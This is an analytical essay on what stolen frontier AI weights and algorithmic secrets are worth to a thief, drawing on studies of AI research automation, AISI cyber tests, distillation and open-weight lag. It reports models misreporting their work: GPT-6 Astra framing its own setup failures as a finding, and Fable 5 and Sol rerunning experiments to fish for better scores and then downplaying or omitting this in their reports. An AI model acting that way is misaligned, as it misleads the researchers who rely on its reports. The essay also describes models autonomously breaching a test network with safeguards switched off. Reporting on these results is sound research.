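Models did much worse on work taken from Epoch AI's own staff. Epoch doesn't train frontier models. Its employees study trends in AI, plan research projects, write articles and design charts. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) graded six models by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities.

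*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. All six still fell short of the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

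TasteVal and the Epoch study can both be right because they test different work. In TasteVal, people had already chosen the problem and written a program that usually scored each attempt in less than ten minutes. A model can do well there by trying sensible combinations of known methods and keeping whatever raises the score, even if its first idea is poor. At Epoch, the model had to decide which question was worth asking and which result mattered, without a score to show when it had chosen badly. The standards also differ. Jaffe and Sherburn asked whether a model used chip time better than an expert, while Hong asked whether an employer could accept the work as it was.

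Building a successor to the stolen model takes some work with quick feedback and some with slow feedback. An engineer who makes a kernel faster or lowers the loss of a small model gets a score within minutes or hours. Someone who uses a few small trials to decide how to train a much larger model may not find out for months whether the decision was right.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models can invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 chip-hours to develop one. Fable 5's method achieved none of SDPO's gains. Sol's achieved 15 per cent of them after a correction for slower training, and seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

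SDPO is a demanding standard, because Owen and Bye picked a method that was already known to work. Most human researchers would probably fail to match it with the same 3,000 hours. SDPO is also only one method, and both models have newer versions. But a much broader study points the same way. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks in 35 laboratories. People chose the topics and provided the hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance. Most of the agents' experiments involved models with no more than 14 billion weights, so this study doesn't show how agents would handle frontier training either.

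Some of the weakness comes from how people run the agents. Zaharia (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, found that agents become anchored to their past attempts and make fewer and smaller changes, until extra computing power hardly helps. Occasionally deleting their history and restarting from the best solution so far improved results by up to 39 per cent over a single agent. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, tested a related method on 13 long tasks. The method splits an agent into several copies with empty conversation histories, lets them work for a while and continues with the most successful one. Its average score was 66 per cent higher than that of a single run with the same computing power.

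The weights don't contain this kind of know-how, so a thief who took only the weight file would not get any better ways the developer may have found to organise its research agents. These two methods, however, are public and simple enough for a thief to copy.

### Secrets held in the weights

General research skill is different from knowledge of the developer's discoveries. For example, a skilled model could help a thief rediscover the Chinchilla rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, but the thief would have to pay for many training runs. A model that had learned the rule from an internal memo could state it without those runs.

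Banerjee suggests that a thief could get secrets out of a model by prompting it, if its developer had trained it on internal documents. He gives no example of this happening. One commenter on his post doubted that current models have such documents in their training data, and questioned whether prompting would reveal the secrets even from a model that had not yet been post-trained.

Developers have a good reason to keep internal documents out of the training data of any model they sell, since customers could ask the model for the secrets in those documents. The reason is weaker for a model that only employees use, and training on the company's own code might make that model more helpful to them. This would make an unreleased model even more attractive to a thief. But employees can also let a model read documents while it works, which doesn't add anything to the weights. Even a model trained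 on every internal document would know more about earlier models than about itself, because its developer would write many of the notes on its training after the training data was complete.

Owen and Bye's study provides some indirect evidence, because it also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, which was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score in the study, but its account never mentioned SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper's results. Owen and Bye then gave Fable 5 the paper's full text, and it also fell short.

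A model can therefore learn a research technique from its training data and apply it later without a hint from the user. That makes Banerjee's idea plausible. But if models given the written method can't fully reproduce its results, a recovered secret may be worth less than it seems. SDPO was also public, so the models may have been trained on several descriptions of it. An internal memo might appear only once in the training data, so the model would be less likely to memorize it.

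A thief would also have trouble recognising a genuine secret, because a model asked about its developer's methods can give a convincing but wrong answer, and the only sure way to check is to test it. A short list of candidates from the model could still save a great deal of work, since the thief might test three possible recipes instead of searching among hundreds.

### Checking the work and keeping up

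The thief also has to know when the model is wrong. In the SDPO study, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Epoch's researchers caught this because they knew what to look for. A group without experienced researchers might believe such a report and spend months building on a method that does nothing.

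The thief could have other copies of the model check each result. The agents in the 936-agent study did this well when they reran the code, and in the first laboratory 20 of the 62 agents corrected their own claims before publication. Jaffe and Sherburn used an agent to look for cheating in TasteVal, but confirmed by hand every case it flagged. Rerunning code can show that a reported number is correct, but not that the result is important enough to justify a large training run. The models' preference for their own work makes them doubtful judges of that importance.

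Anthropic tested a related kind of judgement in August 2026 with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 chose the proposal that experienced researchers preferred 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Anthropic estimated that other human researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, such a test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded. The result still suggests that a thief with no experts would get rather weak guidance from a stolen model on which projects to choose.

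Experiments also take chips, which the model can't supply but can use more efficiently. One way is to let it think longer between experiments, so that it wastes fewer of them. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do this, it was 1.38 times as efficient, although the result was uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero. The extra thinking would also require more inference capacity, especially if the thief's inference stack were poor.

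The developer has the same model and can use it in the same way, so a thief with a tenth of the developer's chips for experiments still gets only a tenth as much from experiments. The developer will also soon have newer models. If efficiency doubles every three months, the developer's best model will be four times as efficient after six months, and a thief still using the stolen one will get only 2.5 per cent as much from experiments as the developer does. Jaffe and Sherburn's confidence interval for the doubling time, 1.7 to 5 months, gives a range of about 1 to 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that a trend from one-chip tasks also holds for large clusters, and that the thief hasn't improved the stolen model.

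## What is a stolen model worth, and for how long?

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while other models keep improving. Its value therefore depends on what the thief would have had without it, and on how soon the thief could get something equally good another way.

### A simple calculation

Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that a thief's own AI programme is eight months behind the leading developer, and both gain one month of progress every month. The thief then steals the developer's best model. The thief's advantage at any point is how many months ahead the best model they can use is of what their own programme would have produced by then.

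If the thief can only run the stolen model, the advantage after t months is 8 − t months. After eight months the thief's own programme has caught up, and the stolen copy is of no further use. Plotted over time, the advantage forms a triangle whose area, 8 × 8 ÷ 2 = 32, is the total benefit, measured in months of lead multiplied by months held. If the thief needs two months to get the model running, their own programme closes two months of the gap in that time, and the total benefit drops to 6 × 6 ÷ 2 = 18. The delay shortens the model's useful life by a quarter but reduces its value by almost half, because the lead is largest in the first months.

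A thief who can build on the model does better. If they make r months of progress on it every month, their advantage after t months is 8 + (r − 1)t. At the old pace, r = 1, they keep the whole eight-month advantage, which adds up to 96 over a year (8 × 12). Stolen know-how instead raises r. A thief who learned enough to make a month and a half of progress every month would have no advantage on the first day, but after a year they would be six months further ahead than without it.

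| What the thief can do | Advantage at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model at once | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Run the model after a two-month delay | 0, then 6 from the third month | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Build on the model at half the old pace | 8 | 5 | 2 | 60 |
| Build on the model at the old pace | 8 | 8 | 8 | 96 |
| Use stolen know-how alone, at one and a half times the old pace | 0 | 3 | 6 | 36 |

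The figure of 96 is generous because it depends on the thief catching up with the best laboratory in the world by jumping eight months ahead, and then keeping pace with it. That is unlikely if the thief's earlier pace came partly from imitating more advanced models. The last row is also optimistic about a single leak, which, much like the weights, gives a one-time jump rather than a lasting increase in pace.

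For someone who can only run the model, the total value of the stolen weights is half the square of the lead, so halving the lead cuts that value to a quarter. The value is therefore very sensitive to how good the alternatives are.

### The network test

The calculation treats every month of lead as equally valuable, but some abilities appear suddenly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports the results for Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run without human help. A stolen copy of Sol would have been almost useless for breaking into a network like this one,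 while a stolen copy of either Astra model would have been very useful.

AISI put the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks at only $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers of the network, Zero Energy, had identified likely threats, reviewed its security, and not deliberately added a way to break in. The institute's earlier test network, which Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat in April 2026, was small and weakly defended.

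AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. This makes its results a better guide to what a thief could do, because the safeguards would not stop a thief for long. The results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions, which still have the safeguards.

The thief would probably pay more than $168. But even if a poor inference stack made every token a hundred times as expensive, the median attack would cost $16,800, which an intelligence service could easily afford. The advantage might not last long, though. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. If defenders use similar models to find and fix their own weaknesses, a stolen model could lose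 much of its value for attacks before the thief has a better one.

### How much inference a thief needs

Selling the model to the public would take far more computing power. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that an eight-chip server generated about 14,800 tokens per second, with each user receiving about 20. To serve a million simultaneous users at that speed, the thief would need about 1,350 such servers, or nearly 11,000 chips, just to generate the answers. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $190 million a year.

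Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by running a stolen model as a public service. A state like Russia lacks OpenAI's chips and economies of scale, so it could not match OpenAI's prices. The exception would be an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on the market, but Banerjee expects its developer would respond by releasing its own best model and win the customers back. A public service could also expose the theft. If the developer had trained the model to react to a secret phrase, it could type that phrase into the service to check whether the weights were its own. Banerjee thinks a thief might get $100 million or more by selling the weights to another government, but doubts they would be worth that much if free models are only a couple of months behind.

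Harris and Harris argued in the Gladstone AI report that more computing power for inference preserves a lead. If two countries have the same weights, the one with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies, or give each copy more time to think. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar point, predicting that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep an advantage because it had more and better chips.

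In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated part of this advantage by studying Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and worked out how much heat they could remove, and from this how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. By their estimate, the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in operation, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

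Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. Together they would have about three fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. A Chinese thief could use more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because China also has Nvidia chips, including smuggled ones, and its companies rent others abroad.

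These figures support Harris and Harris when the total amount of work done decides who wins, as in selling AI services and, to some extent, research. With the same model, Horinger could do about 7 per cent as much work as Colossus 2, or less if the thief's software got poor throughput from Huawei's chips.

A shortage of chips matters much less where a limited amount of work is enough. Horinger has about 45 times the computing power that DeepSeek used, on average, to serve all its customers on the day it described in February 2025. The $168 for an attack on AISI's network would pay for 84 chip-hours if all of it went on renting H100s at $2 per hour, and Horinger could supply that about 23,000 times a day. The conversion is very rough, since AISI's cost may reflect OpenAI's prices rather than the chip time the attack used. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands before a shortage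 of chips prevented a few carefully chosen attacks.

Other government uses need more computing power. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, for which the model might have to read millions of messages every day. The computing power needed would then rise with the number of people watched, so a state with few chips might use a small free model for most of the reading and save the stolen one for messages that look important.

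### What distillation offers instead

A country can get a better model without stealing one, by paying for access, distilling its own from another model's answers, or downloading an openly released one.

| Source of the model | Quality | Who supplies the chips? | Can the developer block its use? | Is it an option for unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | The best on public sale | The provider | Yes | No |
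| Distillation | Usually below the original | The provider for the answers, the copier for the training | In part, if the developer notices | No |
| Open-weight download | Usually some months behind the best | The user | No | No |
| Theft of weights | The best the thief could reach on the day | The thief | Rarely | Yes |

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of the six accused companies' development strategy. They said it had significantly reduced the time and money needed to train a frontier model, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also said the companies used networks of resellers to get around American restrictions on where customers can be located. The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation.

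The advisory is an accusation by one government, and at least one detail conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies say that GPT-5 was among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of those two models.

Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an outside estimate that these exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of examples. According to CNAS, each company's share would exceed that by orders of magnitude, but an equal split gives each company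 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the R1 figure.

It is unclear how much distillation improved the models. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. It argues instead that well-run companies in a very competitive market would not invest so much in something that didn't work. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who wants Chinese companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". This is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but not that the companies would be far behind without it.

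Distillation shortens the useful life of stolen weights because competitors can start learning from a model as soon as its developer sells access to it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Other companies can then learn from MiniMax's model. After a few months, several competitors may have partly reproduced the model that the thief stole.

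Distillation has another advantage over theft for a country with few chips, because the developer's data centres produce the answers, whereas a thief has to run the stolen model on their own machines. CNAS adds that companies use American models to clean their training data and to grade another model's work during reinforcement learning, so distillation can also supply some of what a builder needs for a successor model.

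But many American developers hide their models' reasoning, and the three agencies advise developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers slightly, to make the data less useful. Brundage argues that people sometimes overstate what distillation can do. He points out that R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if DeepSeek did train it partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1. He expects that attackers will sometimes still want the weights themselves, for example when it matters a lot which pretrained model they start from.

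### How soon a free model catches up

An open-weight model is the closest substitute for a stolen one. Anyone can run it in private and change its weights, including to remove its refusals, and no provider can cut them off. A thief who steals a frontier model therefore gains only its lead in quality over the best open-weight model, for as long as that lead lasts.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he took its score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot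 published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka's dates also help us judge the accusation that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 reached Ergo's score around June 9, and Moonshot published K3 on July 27. If Fable 5 was released close to June 9, Moonshot had only about seven weeks to collect the data and train on it, so it could hardly have used it for much besides post-training. K3 still scored below Fable 5, matching a score that a closed model had reached 95 days before K3's release. If the accusation is right, distillation helped Moonshot stay close behind the leading closed models but did not let it catch up with them.

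How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what the test measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based on how long a task models can complete, is about 4.4 months. Mozilla also found that both open and closed models can handle tasks of less than eight hours, so a thief with only short tasks would gain little from stealing a closed model. The lag is longer for cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open-weight model for such work was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

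The next table applies the calculation from the start of this section to these lags, with the best open-weight model in place of the thief's own programme. The calculation assumes that the thief can only run the stolen model and that the lag stays constant. The last row uses a forecast by Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

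| Measure of the lag | Months | Total value if the model runs at once | Total value after a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI's average, from Mozilla | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Barry, cyberattacks | 6.5 | 21 | 10 |
| Ahmed, if Chinese models fall behind | 9 | 40.5 | 24.5 |

A thief who needs two months to get a stolen model running gains almost nothing if its own models are three months behind, but about fifty times as much if they are nine months behind. Restrictions that keep Chinese developers further behind therefore make American weights more attractive to steal, although a shortage of chips would also limit what the thief could do with them. This applies only if developers elsewhere don't publish equally good models in the meantime.

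It is risky to assume a constant lag in the abilities that matter most. AISI found in 2026 that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in cyber tests than in 2025, when it had put them 6 to 10 months behind. But it warned that this finding didn't show whether they would repeat the recent jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Barry's lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as good at cyberattacks as GPT-6.2 Astra by around mid-2027. If open-weight developers can't repeat the jump that quickly, a stolen copy will stay valuable for longer.

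### Why unreleased models are the exception

None of the alternatives works for a model that its developer keeps private. Nobody outside the company can buy access to it or train on its answers. Open-weight developers can't learn from its behaviour and may not know what it can do. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so the gap between open-weight models and the best existing ones is probably longer than 93 days.

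Suppose a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight developers match it three months after that. Someone who steals it on the first day has a six-month lead, compared with three months for someone who steals it at release. If the thief can run the model immediately, the total value is 18 for the earlier theft and 4.5 for the later one. If getting it running takes two months, the values are 8 and 0.5, a sixteenfold difference. The difference is greater if the stolen model can speed up the thief's own research, because the lead may then last beyond the release.

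But an unreleased model is also likely to take longer to set up, especially if its architecture is new. If setup took four months, the total value would fall to 2, less than half that of a released model that ran immediately. Stolen code and documents would therefore make the most difference in the thefts with the highest potential value.

An unreleased model may also suddenly lose its special value. If the developer discovers the theft, it can release the model early, as Banerjee suggests, and tighten its security. A thief who wants to keep the advantage therefore has a reason to use the model quietly, which rules out the most profitable ways of selling it.

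### Which should a laboratory protect?

Security costs money and slows research, so laboratories can't protect everything equally. Brundage would concentrate on protecting the weights. Almost everyone who uses a model, including the developer's own researchers, can do so without direct access to its weights, so a company can restrict that access and require several people to approve any transfer. He expects that protecting much of the algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because they pass easily from person to person. He thinks these secrets are valuable only to people with the hardware to use them, and that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas.

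Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed in 2024 that weights would eventually need extreme protection, especially those of a model that could do AI research by itself. But he thought algorithmic secrets needed it years earlier, because laboratories were already working out the methods behind such models. He argued that stealing GPT-4 without its recipe would do China little good, whereas the algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as a cluster ten times larger. He was also more hopeful about keeping them secret. He reasoned that perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know how a particular breakthrough works in detail, and that some trading firms keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour.

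In this simple calculation, stolen weights give the thief an eight-month advantage immediately, while know-how that makes the thief's progress 50% faster takes 16 months to give the same advantage. A laboratory that expects its most dangerous models in three years therefore has more to lose from an early leak of know-how than from the theft of a current model, which will soon be out of date. Shortly before such a model is ready, the theft of weights would do more harm, because a thief would no longer have time to use the know-how to build their own model.

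The two views also rest on different assumptions about know-how. Brundage has to assume that a thief can use the weights without the developer's staff. If using them took years of experience inside the laboratory, the weights would need much less protection. Aschenbrenner has to assume that the secrets are explicit enough for a competitor to use, that few enough people know them for a company to keep them secret, and that nobody else will discover them for a long time. The last assumption looks doubtful because DeepSeek published R1 so soon after OpenAI released o1.

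If most of the valuable know-how is tacit, that also supports Brundage's view. A laboratory has little need to guard skills that a spy can't write down, except by keeping the people who have them. Secrecy helps most with knowledge that is too large to pass on in conversation but easy to copy from a server, such as a long training pipeline or a record of failed experiments.

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights leaves the choice to each organisation. This makes sense if laboratories differ in what they know and in who is likely to steal from them. A rival company with a million chips might prefer a pretraining recipe to the weights, while a criminal group would not. But the advice assumes that a laboratory can judge how much its know-how would help a particular thief, and OpenAI reportedly misjudged how far its own reasoning method had spread.
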